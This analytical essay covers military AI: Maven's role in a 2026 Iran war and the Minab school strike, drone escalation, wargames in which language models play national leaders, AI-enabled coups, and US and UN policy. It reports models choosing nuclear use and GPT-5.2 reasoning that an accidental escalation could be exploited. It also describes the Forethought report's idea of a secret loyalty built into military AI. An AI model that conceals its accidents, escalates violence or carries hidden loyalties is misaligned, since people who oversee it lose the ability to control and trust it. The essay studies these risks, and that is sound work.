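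Very short deadlines are dangerous whether a human or a machine makes the decision, and human judgment under that pressure can be worse. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The war with Iran is the best evidence so far of how AI affects the speed of a large campaign. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by the end of the 38th, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That leaves about 12,000 targets for the other 37 days, or about 325 a day, less than a third of the first day's pace.

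The slowdown suggests that something other than the software limited the campaign after the first day. Commanders had presumably prepared many of the opening strikes in advance, with aircraft and missiles in position. Later, their forces had to find new targets, reload and fly again.

Maven's contribution to the first day's strikes is uncertain. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder says Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Neither figure shows how many targets the United States would have hit without Maven.

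Estimates of the time saved also differ. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a reduction from hours or days to minutes. Cooper may have been referring to sorting data, and Sandboxx to planning a whole strike. The difference between seconds and minutes matters little for a distant target. If planning used to take ten hours and the flight takes two, cutting the planning to ten minutes reduces the total from 12 hours to two hours and ten minutes. Cutting it to ten seconds saves less than another ten minutes.

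Warnings to pilots improved even more clearly. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to the cockpit in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. At 900 km/h, a plane covers 375 km in 25 minutes and about 600 metres in two and a half seconds. The movement phase almost disappears here because only a message has to reach the pilot.

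Damage assessment also got faster. Klare writes that Maven can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, although a drone or satellite still has to observe the damage first. Maven may also reduce the number of planners needed. Hvylya, summarising an investigation by The Economist, reports that the retired colonel who led Maven's development for an Army corps said it let staff plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. His role means he is not a neutral source, and planning with fewer people is not necessarily faster.

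### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Early reports gave higher figures, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. The school building had once been part of a military base, and Just Security notes that it shared a block with buildings the Revolutionary Guards' navy was still using.

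In March, American officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause of the deadly school strike in Iran and blamed human error. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September, American press reports about the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry gave AI a larger role, citing overreliance on Maven along with outdated intelligence and images. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

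CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, summarised one of these American reports. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

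EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Maven probably received old data and probably recommended the site, and a person probably approved it, assuming that somebody or something else had checked. It is fair to call this human error, but the software made it easier to assume this.

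The role of speed is harder to judge. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system for years, so haste didn't cause that error. But Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which a reviewer could have found by comparing new pictures with old ones. If that took an hour per target, 125 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, according to Vision of Humanity. At that rate, one person could get through all 1,000 in less than six hours.

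The Pentagon, with more than 100,000 Maven users, could surely have found 125 reviewers. The argument for near-instant decisions is convincing for an incoming missile, but it doesn't apply to a building that has stood in the same place for years, such as a school. Another hour of review, or another day before the war began, would have had very little downside.

AI could do much of this checking, since software can compare images of thousands of sites overnight. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But this may not work. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features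 that prevent such harm in their AI tools, so they don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

### Faster battles, longer wars

In a fully unmanned force, detection, decision and much of the assessment would run at machine speed wherever the two sides were close together. A clash between two swarms might be over in minutes, but the next one couldn't start until more drones arrived by ship, which could take more than a week. The war might therefore consist of very short battles with long waits between them.

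Faster decisions would let a force launch its drones sooner, but production and shipping would still determine how many it has. Suppose a force has 10,000 drones near the enemy and receives 100 new ones a day. If it launches 1,000 a day, its stock lasts 11 days. If faster decisions let it launch 2,000 a day, the stock lasts a little over five days. Once the stock runs out, the force can launch only the 100 drones that arrive each day, so by day 100 it has launched 20,000 in either case.

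A fast opening can still shorten a war if it destroys the enemy's launchers, ports or factories before they can be used. The force that launches 2,000 drones a day has a better chance of doing that, especially if the defences can only shoot down a fixed number each day. If the enemy can still fight afterwards, the pace of the war depends on how fast factories can build drones and ships can deliver them.

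Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, but Iran survived. Turse (2026) reports in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* that President Trump agreed in June to terms that restored the status quo, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal. The conflict nevertheless entered its sixth month, as International Business Times' *The Forever War* (2026) reported in August. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

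Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A shortage of targets in July is strong evidence that finding them faster would not have ended the war. In late November Iran was still attacking the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the strait. The war might have gone on even longer without Maven, though, and we can't conclude from one war that fast targeting never shortens a conflict.

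## Whether war without soldiers escalates more easily

A clash that machines settle in minutes may leave governments no time to decide whether they want a war. How often such clashes would happen and spread also depends on how people react to losing only machines. Two fully unmanned forces have never faced each other, so the evidence comes from wargames, simulations in which language models play the leaders, and a few drone incidents.

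### When the aircraft has no crew

Leaders suffer politically when their own soldiers die, and sending machines removes most of that risk. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Generous and colleagues raise the same possibility for autonomous forces, suggesting that governments may start wars for lesser reasons if few or none of their own people would die.

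Shooting down a drone can provoke less retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The best-known case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations between the two countries were already bad. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites but, by his own account, called them off ten minutes beforehand because a general had told him that 150 people would die. He considered that out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, and added that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The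 World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident didn't start a war because the aircraft was a drone.

A crew's death doesn't always lead to retaliation. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

Incidents like these differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard, so Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan the American response to the same fictional crisis. A country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone and the other three that it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom had died.

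All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If losing a crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is one in 35. The discussions also differed in tone. The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

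Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had survived.

This is good evidence that American officers react differently to the loss of one drone, but weaker evidence about how a whole crisis would develop, because Katunia never got to respond and presidents also have to consider voters. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were also more willing to shoot down drones. He therefore expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but less intense, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave.

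Unmanned forces could make crises more frequent but each one less likely to lead to war, so their effect on the chance of a major war depends on the size of each change. Suppose two rivals have ten crises in a decade, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is 40 percent. If unmanned forces triple the number of crises but cut the risk in each to 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent. If they cut the risk only to 2 percent, the chance rises to 45 percent. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

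This restraint might not carry over to a fully unmanned force, for two reasons. First, players called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", which nobody would say of a drone carrier or half the fleet. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses once they weaken a country's ability to fight. Second, Trump called off the strikes to spare people at the Iranian sites, a reason that would not have applied if the sites had been unmanned. When both forces are unmanned, a government might therefore find it as easy to retaliate for the first loss as to ignore it.

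### Showing resolve without soldiers

During the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that could never have stopped the Soviet army. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it deterred an attack anyway, because the deaths of thousands of Americans would have drawn their country into the war. A garrison of drones would lack this effect. If an enemy can destroy it without killing anyone, the country that sent it can more easily stay out of the war, and the enemy knows this.

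*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study from January 2020, tested the idea in a wargame. Players represented the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future where their forces relied heavily on autonomous systems. The game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation the players had not intended. Because the game was exploratory, it shows that unintended escalation can happen but not how often it would.

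Lin-Greenberg's teams seem to have shared the intuition about crews. After losing a drone, one team decided to show resolve by escorting later drones with crewed fighter jets, an option a fully unmanned force would not have.

A government could still show that it is serious without risking soldiers by changing how much autonomy it gives its systems, as players in the RAND game did. Giving up control can be a powerful threat because the enemy can no longer hope that a leader will back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible for this reason. A government that wants to look determined may therefore be tempted to let its machines answer attacks automatically.

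### How two sets of red lines could start a war

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, leaders tighten their fleets' red lines to look tough during negotiations. Each counterattack is so strong that it crosses the other side's next red line.

For example, suppose East and West patrol a strait with unmanned boats and drones, and each has given its AI system the same four rules:

1. Shoot down any drone that crosses the middle line.
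2. If the enemy shoots down one of our drones, sink the boat that fired.
3. If the enemy sinks one of our boats, destroy the launcher on the coast that did it.
4. If the enemy attacks our coast, attack every launcher and drone base within range.

| Time | Event | Rule | Could somebody wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A navigation fault takes one of East's drones 400 metres over the line | None | |
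| 10 seconds | West's boat shoots it down | West's first | Hardly, since the drone might be attacking |
| 3 minutes | A missile from East's coast sinks the boat | East's second | Yes, because other drones can follow the boat |
| 9 minutes | West destroys the launcher and kills four maintenance workers | West's third | Yes, unless the launcher is about to fire again |
| 20 minutes | East attacks all of West's launchers and bases within range | East's fourth | Only at the risk of losing its own launchers |
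| 21 minutes | West detects hundreds of drones and missiles and launches everything it has | West's fourth | Almost impossible |

Both systems follow their rules perfectly, and each government could honestly describe its rules as defensive, but the exchange escalates because each response does more damage than the one before. If each reply destroyed twice as much as the last, the tenth reply to the loss of one drone would destroy about 1,000 drones, whereas if each destroyed half as much, the exchange would soon die out.

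A one-hour delay before East's second rule would probably stop the sequence. East's officers could see from the drone's last messages that it was off course and tell West. Waiting would add little risk, since a boat travelling at 20 knots covers only 37 km in an hour. The same delay before the fourth rule would be much more dangerous, because East could lose its launchers while it waited. A delay is therefore best early in the sequence, even though the stakes at that point still look too small to need one.

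Only one side has to pause to stop the escalation, because each rule responds to a new attack. If East doesn't sink the boat, West's third rule never applies. Such a pause doesn't require the enemy's agreement, so it is much easier to arrange than a market-wide halt like the one that ended the flash crash.

A human check would help less if it came a step later. Suppose West requires an officer's approval before it attacks anything on land. The officer knows that East's drone crossed the line and that East then sank a boat. Only East knows about the navigation fault, so the officer may well approve the strike. For the check to be useful, the officer needs a phone line to the other side as well as the authority to refuse.

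During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders agreed that if Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 spy plane, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. On 27 October, Soviet officers shot one down without authorization from Moscow, killing the pilot. President Kennedy decided to wait, though a system that applied the agreed rule automatically would have bombed the site. He said the United States should destroy the sites if they fired on more planes, but the crisis ended the next day. Kempkey and colleagues note that no Cold War proxy conflict became a war between great powers, and attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide. They expect autonomous systems to shorten that time.

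Automatic rules may also deter deliberate attacks. If East is certain that West will sink any boat that fires, it has less reason to test whether West's leaders mean what they say. But that certainty doesn't prevent incidents caused by a faulty navigation unit. A government could keep much of the benefit by automating only the immediate defence, limiting how much damage any reply may do, and leaving retaliation to people.

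### What language models do in simulated crises

The rules in the strait are fixed, but an AI commander could choose its own responses. Researchers have tested how language models might choose by giving them the role of a country's leader or adviser.

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such tests in 2024, with models that are long out of date. They put the models in charge of invented nations, and most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and a few used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports these results in its review of earlier work.

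Payne's tournament used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action didn't have to match the announcement. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

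In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes short of an all-out attack on the enemy's homeland. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 possible actions. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

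Deadlines seem to have had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in an ordinary test may not stay restrained when it is about to lose, a common situation in war.

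The models also handled accidents badly. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accidental escalation could be useful because the enemy might think it was willing to act unpredictably. In the strait, the equivalent would be East discovering the navigation fault and deciding not to mention it.

The 95 percent figure should not be read as a forecast, because the games differed from a real crisis. They had winners, nobody could die, some prompts told the models that an opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was designed to take risks. A model may have treated the crisis as a strategy game. In an open-ended crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

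Jensen's team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a very different design. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and most of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 percent.

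The two sets of results are closer than they look because Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, 45 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in study design, since a model that answers a single question has no losing position to escape from. An AI system commanding a real force would make thousands of decisions, so even a very low rate of bad ones could be dangerous.

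The answers also vary between runs and with small changes to the prompt. In the benchmark, five runs of the same escalation question all gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests nine models in a game over a fictional resource, in which only one side has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. The models see the same nine rounds of history before choosing a move, and only the language of the prompt changes. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

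A simulated crisis can show that a model is capable of a certain choice and that a deadline or a change of wording makes it more likely. That is enough reason to keep such a model away from the decision to retaliate. The simulation can't show how often a real system would make that choice, because a real system would have different instructions, different data and probably further training. Lin-Greenberg's human players had no real lives at stake either, but they had the training and habits of the people who would make such decisions.

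### Destroying the factories early

Even careful leaders might start a war if waiting would make them weaker. Suppose two countries can make the same number of drones today, but one doubles its capacity every year and the other every two years. After four years, the first has 16 times its current capacity and the second has four times, so the first outproduces the second four to one. The faster country may promise never to use this advantage, but it can't prove it will keep that promise. The slower country therefore has a motive to attack while the two are still equal, as did the side that armed first in the earlier example of arming now or building factories.

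An early strike gains less time than it seems to. If the faster country loses half its factories, it can rebuild them in a year at its usual rate. If it loses 90 percent, rebuilding takes a little over three years. The attacker would then have to strike again, against an enemy that expected it and had strong reason to retaliate. A single raid is therefore unattractive unless the attacker can use the extra time to overtake its rival.

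AI data centres might be more tempting targets because the same AI systems could run the factories, design the weapons and command the force. Generous and colleagues warn that a lead of several months in AI could give a country a massive advantage, and that rivals who fear this could strike its AI infrastructure. They also ask whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if the military relied on their work. Nobody knows how a government would respond to such a strike, because states haven't made their red lines on AI clear.

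*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think an attack is possible if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also note that a race would add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

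Some of these doubts apply less to drone factories. A data centre looks like an ordinary business, but a plant that makes a million attack drones a year is obviously a threat. Satellite images can also show factories growing, whereas a country's lead in AI is hard to measure. This visibility could reduce the risk of war through miscalculation, but it could also show a worried rival when it is about to fall behind.

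Automation also makes a factory easier to attack in one respect, because a strike on it would kill few people. If leaders are readier to use force when nobody dies, they are more likely to attack an unmanned factory than one with 4,000 workers. The government that owns the factory might also be slower to retaliate, although losing a large part of its arms industry would hurt it much more than losing a Predator drone.

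### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

A country losing to an unmanned force could threaten to use nuclear weapons. Amodei isn't sure that this threat would still work against a country with powerful AI. He suggests that such an AI could find and attack nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches with a cyberattack. The attacker might also avoid any single act that clearly justified a nuclear response.

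His other doubt, in a footnote, is that an attacker might call the defender's bluff, which would require no new technology. A drone swarm could fall between a conventional attack and a nuclear one in seriousness, and it is unclear whether a democracy would start a nuclear war to stop it. This seems the more immediate of the two worries. If the drones took one island, then a port, then a province, each step might look too small to risk the country's cities over.

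According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that deterrence would survive because states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one before it can fire. The chance of sinking all five is 59 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each, it is 95 percent, which leaves a one-in-20 chance that at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to destroy many cities. Few governments would accept that risk for a conquest.

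This calculation assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. A new sensor that could detect one submarine might detect them all, so the defender needs several kinds of weapon as well as several submarines. Generous and colleagues recommend this too, but warn that it could start a destabilizing arms race. A government may also fire its missiles early in a crisis if it believes, even wrongly, that they are about to become useless.

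According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. Rendall's team doubts that all the nuclear powers would keep to such a rule. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and a weaker state that feared such an attack might want something similar.

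The assurances cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if every government keeps its promise, an AI commander in a conventional war could bring that decision closer, for example by attacking a radar that also gives warning of nuclear missiles. It could also prepare the assessment that a president has ten minutes to read before deciding.

### How a war between machines would end

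Wars usually become harder to continue as people die, because families grieve, armies run short of soldiers and voters turn against the leaders responsible. If only machines are lost, the remaining pressure to stop is mainly financial. Launching 10,000 LUCAS drones a day at $35,000 each would cost about $128 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of the American economy, so a rich country could continue for a long time. A poorer one might have to stop sooner, or might decide it can't win this way and look for a way to hurt the enemy more.

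One hopeful possibility is that a war would end once one side had lost its machines. A country that has lost its drones and can't replace them leaves its people exposed to the enemy's weapons, so a sensible government would negotiate before the enemy used them. The Oregon Daily Emerald's 1972 idea of a war that destroys only components would then nearly come true. But both sides would have to agree on who was winning, and a government that expected its factories to produce a better drone next month would have little reason to surrender.

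Each side would more likely attack what the other's machines depend on, including power stations, ports, data centres and mines, most of which also serve civilians. Hospitals and water pumps run on the same grid as the drone factory. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require attackers to avoid excessive harm to them, but a power station that supplies a weapons plant can be a lawful target. As militaries rely more on factories to fight, more of the economy becomes worth attacking.

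People might also become targets because they are what a government cares about most. If destroying 10,000 drones puts no pressure on a government, its enemy may attack its citizens instead. Such attacks often fail. In the Second World War, both sides kept bombing cities, killing hundreds of thousands of British and German civilians, though the bombing made neither country surrender. So a war in which the attacker loses no soldiers could still kill a great many people on the other side.

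Critch and Tsimerman take this to its extreme. In their story, leaders want to reverse the automatic policies, but doing so is difficult and makes them look weak. The machines keep fighting even as the people they are supposed to defend die out. This would require factories and fleets that need no people, and governments that never built a reliable way to stop them.

Stopping a war without soldiers would be easier in some ways than stopping an ordinary one. A government could order its drones home without explaining to anyone why their friends had died for nothing. But a truce that covered only the drones would leave the factories running. If capacity doubled every year, a side that secretly kept expanding for six months while its rival paused would end up with 41 percent more capacity. Each side would want to inspect the other's plants before it agreed to stop building.

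## Who controls an army that needs no people

A very small group of people could order a fully unmanned force to halt, or to attack the country that built it. In an ordinary army, the same order passes through thousands of soldiers, some of whom may refuse.

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving Algeria independence. In a broadcast, de Gaulle told the troops to disobey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many stopped cooperating, and the revolt collapsed within days. Civilians can refuse too. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin's government district for Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician. Ministry officials ignored his orders, a general strike cut off power, water and trains, and Kapp gave up after four days.

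A fully unmanned force would have no conscripts who could disobey and no arms workers who could strike. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He also worries that a democratic government that needs so few people could get around the safeguards against using its army at home. A balance of power between countries would not solve this problem, since each government could still repress its own population.

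Plots also become easier to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of refusing and warning someone. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If it needs five, the chance is 95 percent. Real soldiers tend to obey or refuse together because they watch what their comrades do, so needing many people protects a country less than this calculation suggests.

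### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy. The simplest way is for a head of state or a general to replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Another is for someone at an AI company to build a *secret loyalty* into its systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A few officials or executives could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

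In a fully unmanned force, the first route requires no deception. The government would be replacing soldiers anyway, and a system that openly obeys the president might look like a well-disciplined army. A secret loyalty would be harder to arrange, but if one AI system commanded the whole force, a single hidden instruction could reach every weapon. In both cases the machines do what some person wants, which would not be true if the commanding system pursued its own goals.

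Nobody has staged such a coup, so the report's case rests on reasoning about what AI systems could do. But a coup wouldn't need the scenario's entire force. Coups have often succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, and a few thousand drones under the plotters' control might replace those battalions.

### States that don't need their citizens

Binder argues more broadly that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that need has helped to keep governments accountable. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and often do.

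The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because men too young to vote were being drafted for Vietnam. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and gave them no say, so dependence on citizens is not enough to make a government accountable. Oil money doesn't always undo accountability, either. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

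The argument therefore seems strongest for countries whose institutions are already weak. It also depends on how much of the economy is automated. A government with unmanned weapons but an ordinary economy still needs people to work and pay taxes, and a long general strike would ruin it. Binder's petrostate requires robots to do nearly all the work, in civilian industry as well as arms factories.

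### How reliable human refusal is

People have often obeyed terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. About a dozen of the roughly 500 men accepted at first. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him, and his troops went in.

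This record shows that refusal is an unreliable check, but Algiers is good evidence that it can change the outcome, so losing it could matter. A stronger argument for unmanned forces is that officers organise most coups. An unmanned force under an elected government would remove the danger of a junta, provided that whoever controlled it respected the next election.

Machines might refuse orders more reliably than people. Engineers could train the commanding system to reject an order to fire on a crowd or arrest a parliament, and fatigue, fear or a wish to please comrades wouldn't affect it. This works only if the leader can't retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one. The system must also be able to detect what its orders are for. A leader could order one group of drones to guard the parliament's doors, another to jam telephones for an exercise and a third to escort certain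 politicians home. Each order looks routine, and a leader who controls the incoming reports can make the whole plan look like protection against terrorists. An enemy could also exploit the safeguard by faking evidence of a coup so that the force stops fighting.

Technicians might keep some leverage, because drones need electricity, ships need repairs and software needs updates. Their leverage depends largely on how quickly a strike would affect the force. The strike against Kapp defeated him within four days, but *Defiant*, DARPA's unmanned ship, is supposed to last up to 90 days without people, so a strike at its shipyard could take effect much too late. Power workers can cut the supply within minutes, though a base with its own generators would keep running. Software staff could probably stop the force fastest, if they still had access and the leader couldn't replace or threaten them. A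 leader could threaten a staff of 50 by posting a drone outside each person's home.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Testers must also show that the weapons work under realistic conditions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Human-supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

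The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does not say clearly what level of judgment is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving that ambiguity in place. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who cited the directive and said that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is accurate only in the loose sense that a person activates the weapon.

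It's also unclear how far the directive would apply to an AI commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead.

Even a strict rule requiring human judgment would not solve Amodei's problem. A president who personally approved every strike on a crowd of protesters would be following the rule. Such rules are meant to stop machines from killing by mistake, and they can do that without increasing the number of people who have to agree to a strike.

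In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which seems to leave no place in it for an AI commander, but it sets no minimum number of individuals.

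Congress could make the rules harder to change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would put the directive's review process into law and require ways to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them off. The draft would also require records of how each system selects targets and forbid AI from deciding on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate rules' passage through Congress uncertain. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to include robust guardrails in the final bill.

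### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Many governments hoped its review conference in November 2026 would begin negotiations on a binding treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

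Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back at the five-day conference, which ran through the final night. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Under the draft at about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

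A group of government experts will work on this text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

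The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", which seems generous. The experts' previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, so moving on to the instrument itself is progress, but either Russia or the United States can still block it. Løvold concludes that governments wanting binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. They did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize them, but it probably wouldn't bind the countries most able to build a fully unmanned force.

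A binding protocol under the convention would also do little to stop a ruler from using drones at home. The convention applies to civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances, and a government would probably describe protests against its rule as disturbances of that kind.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

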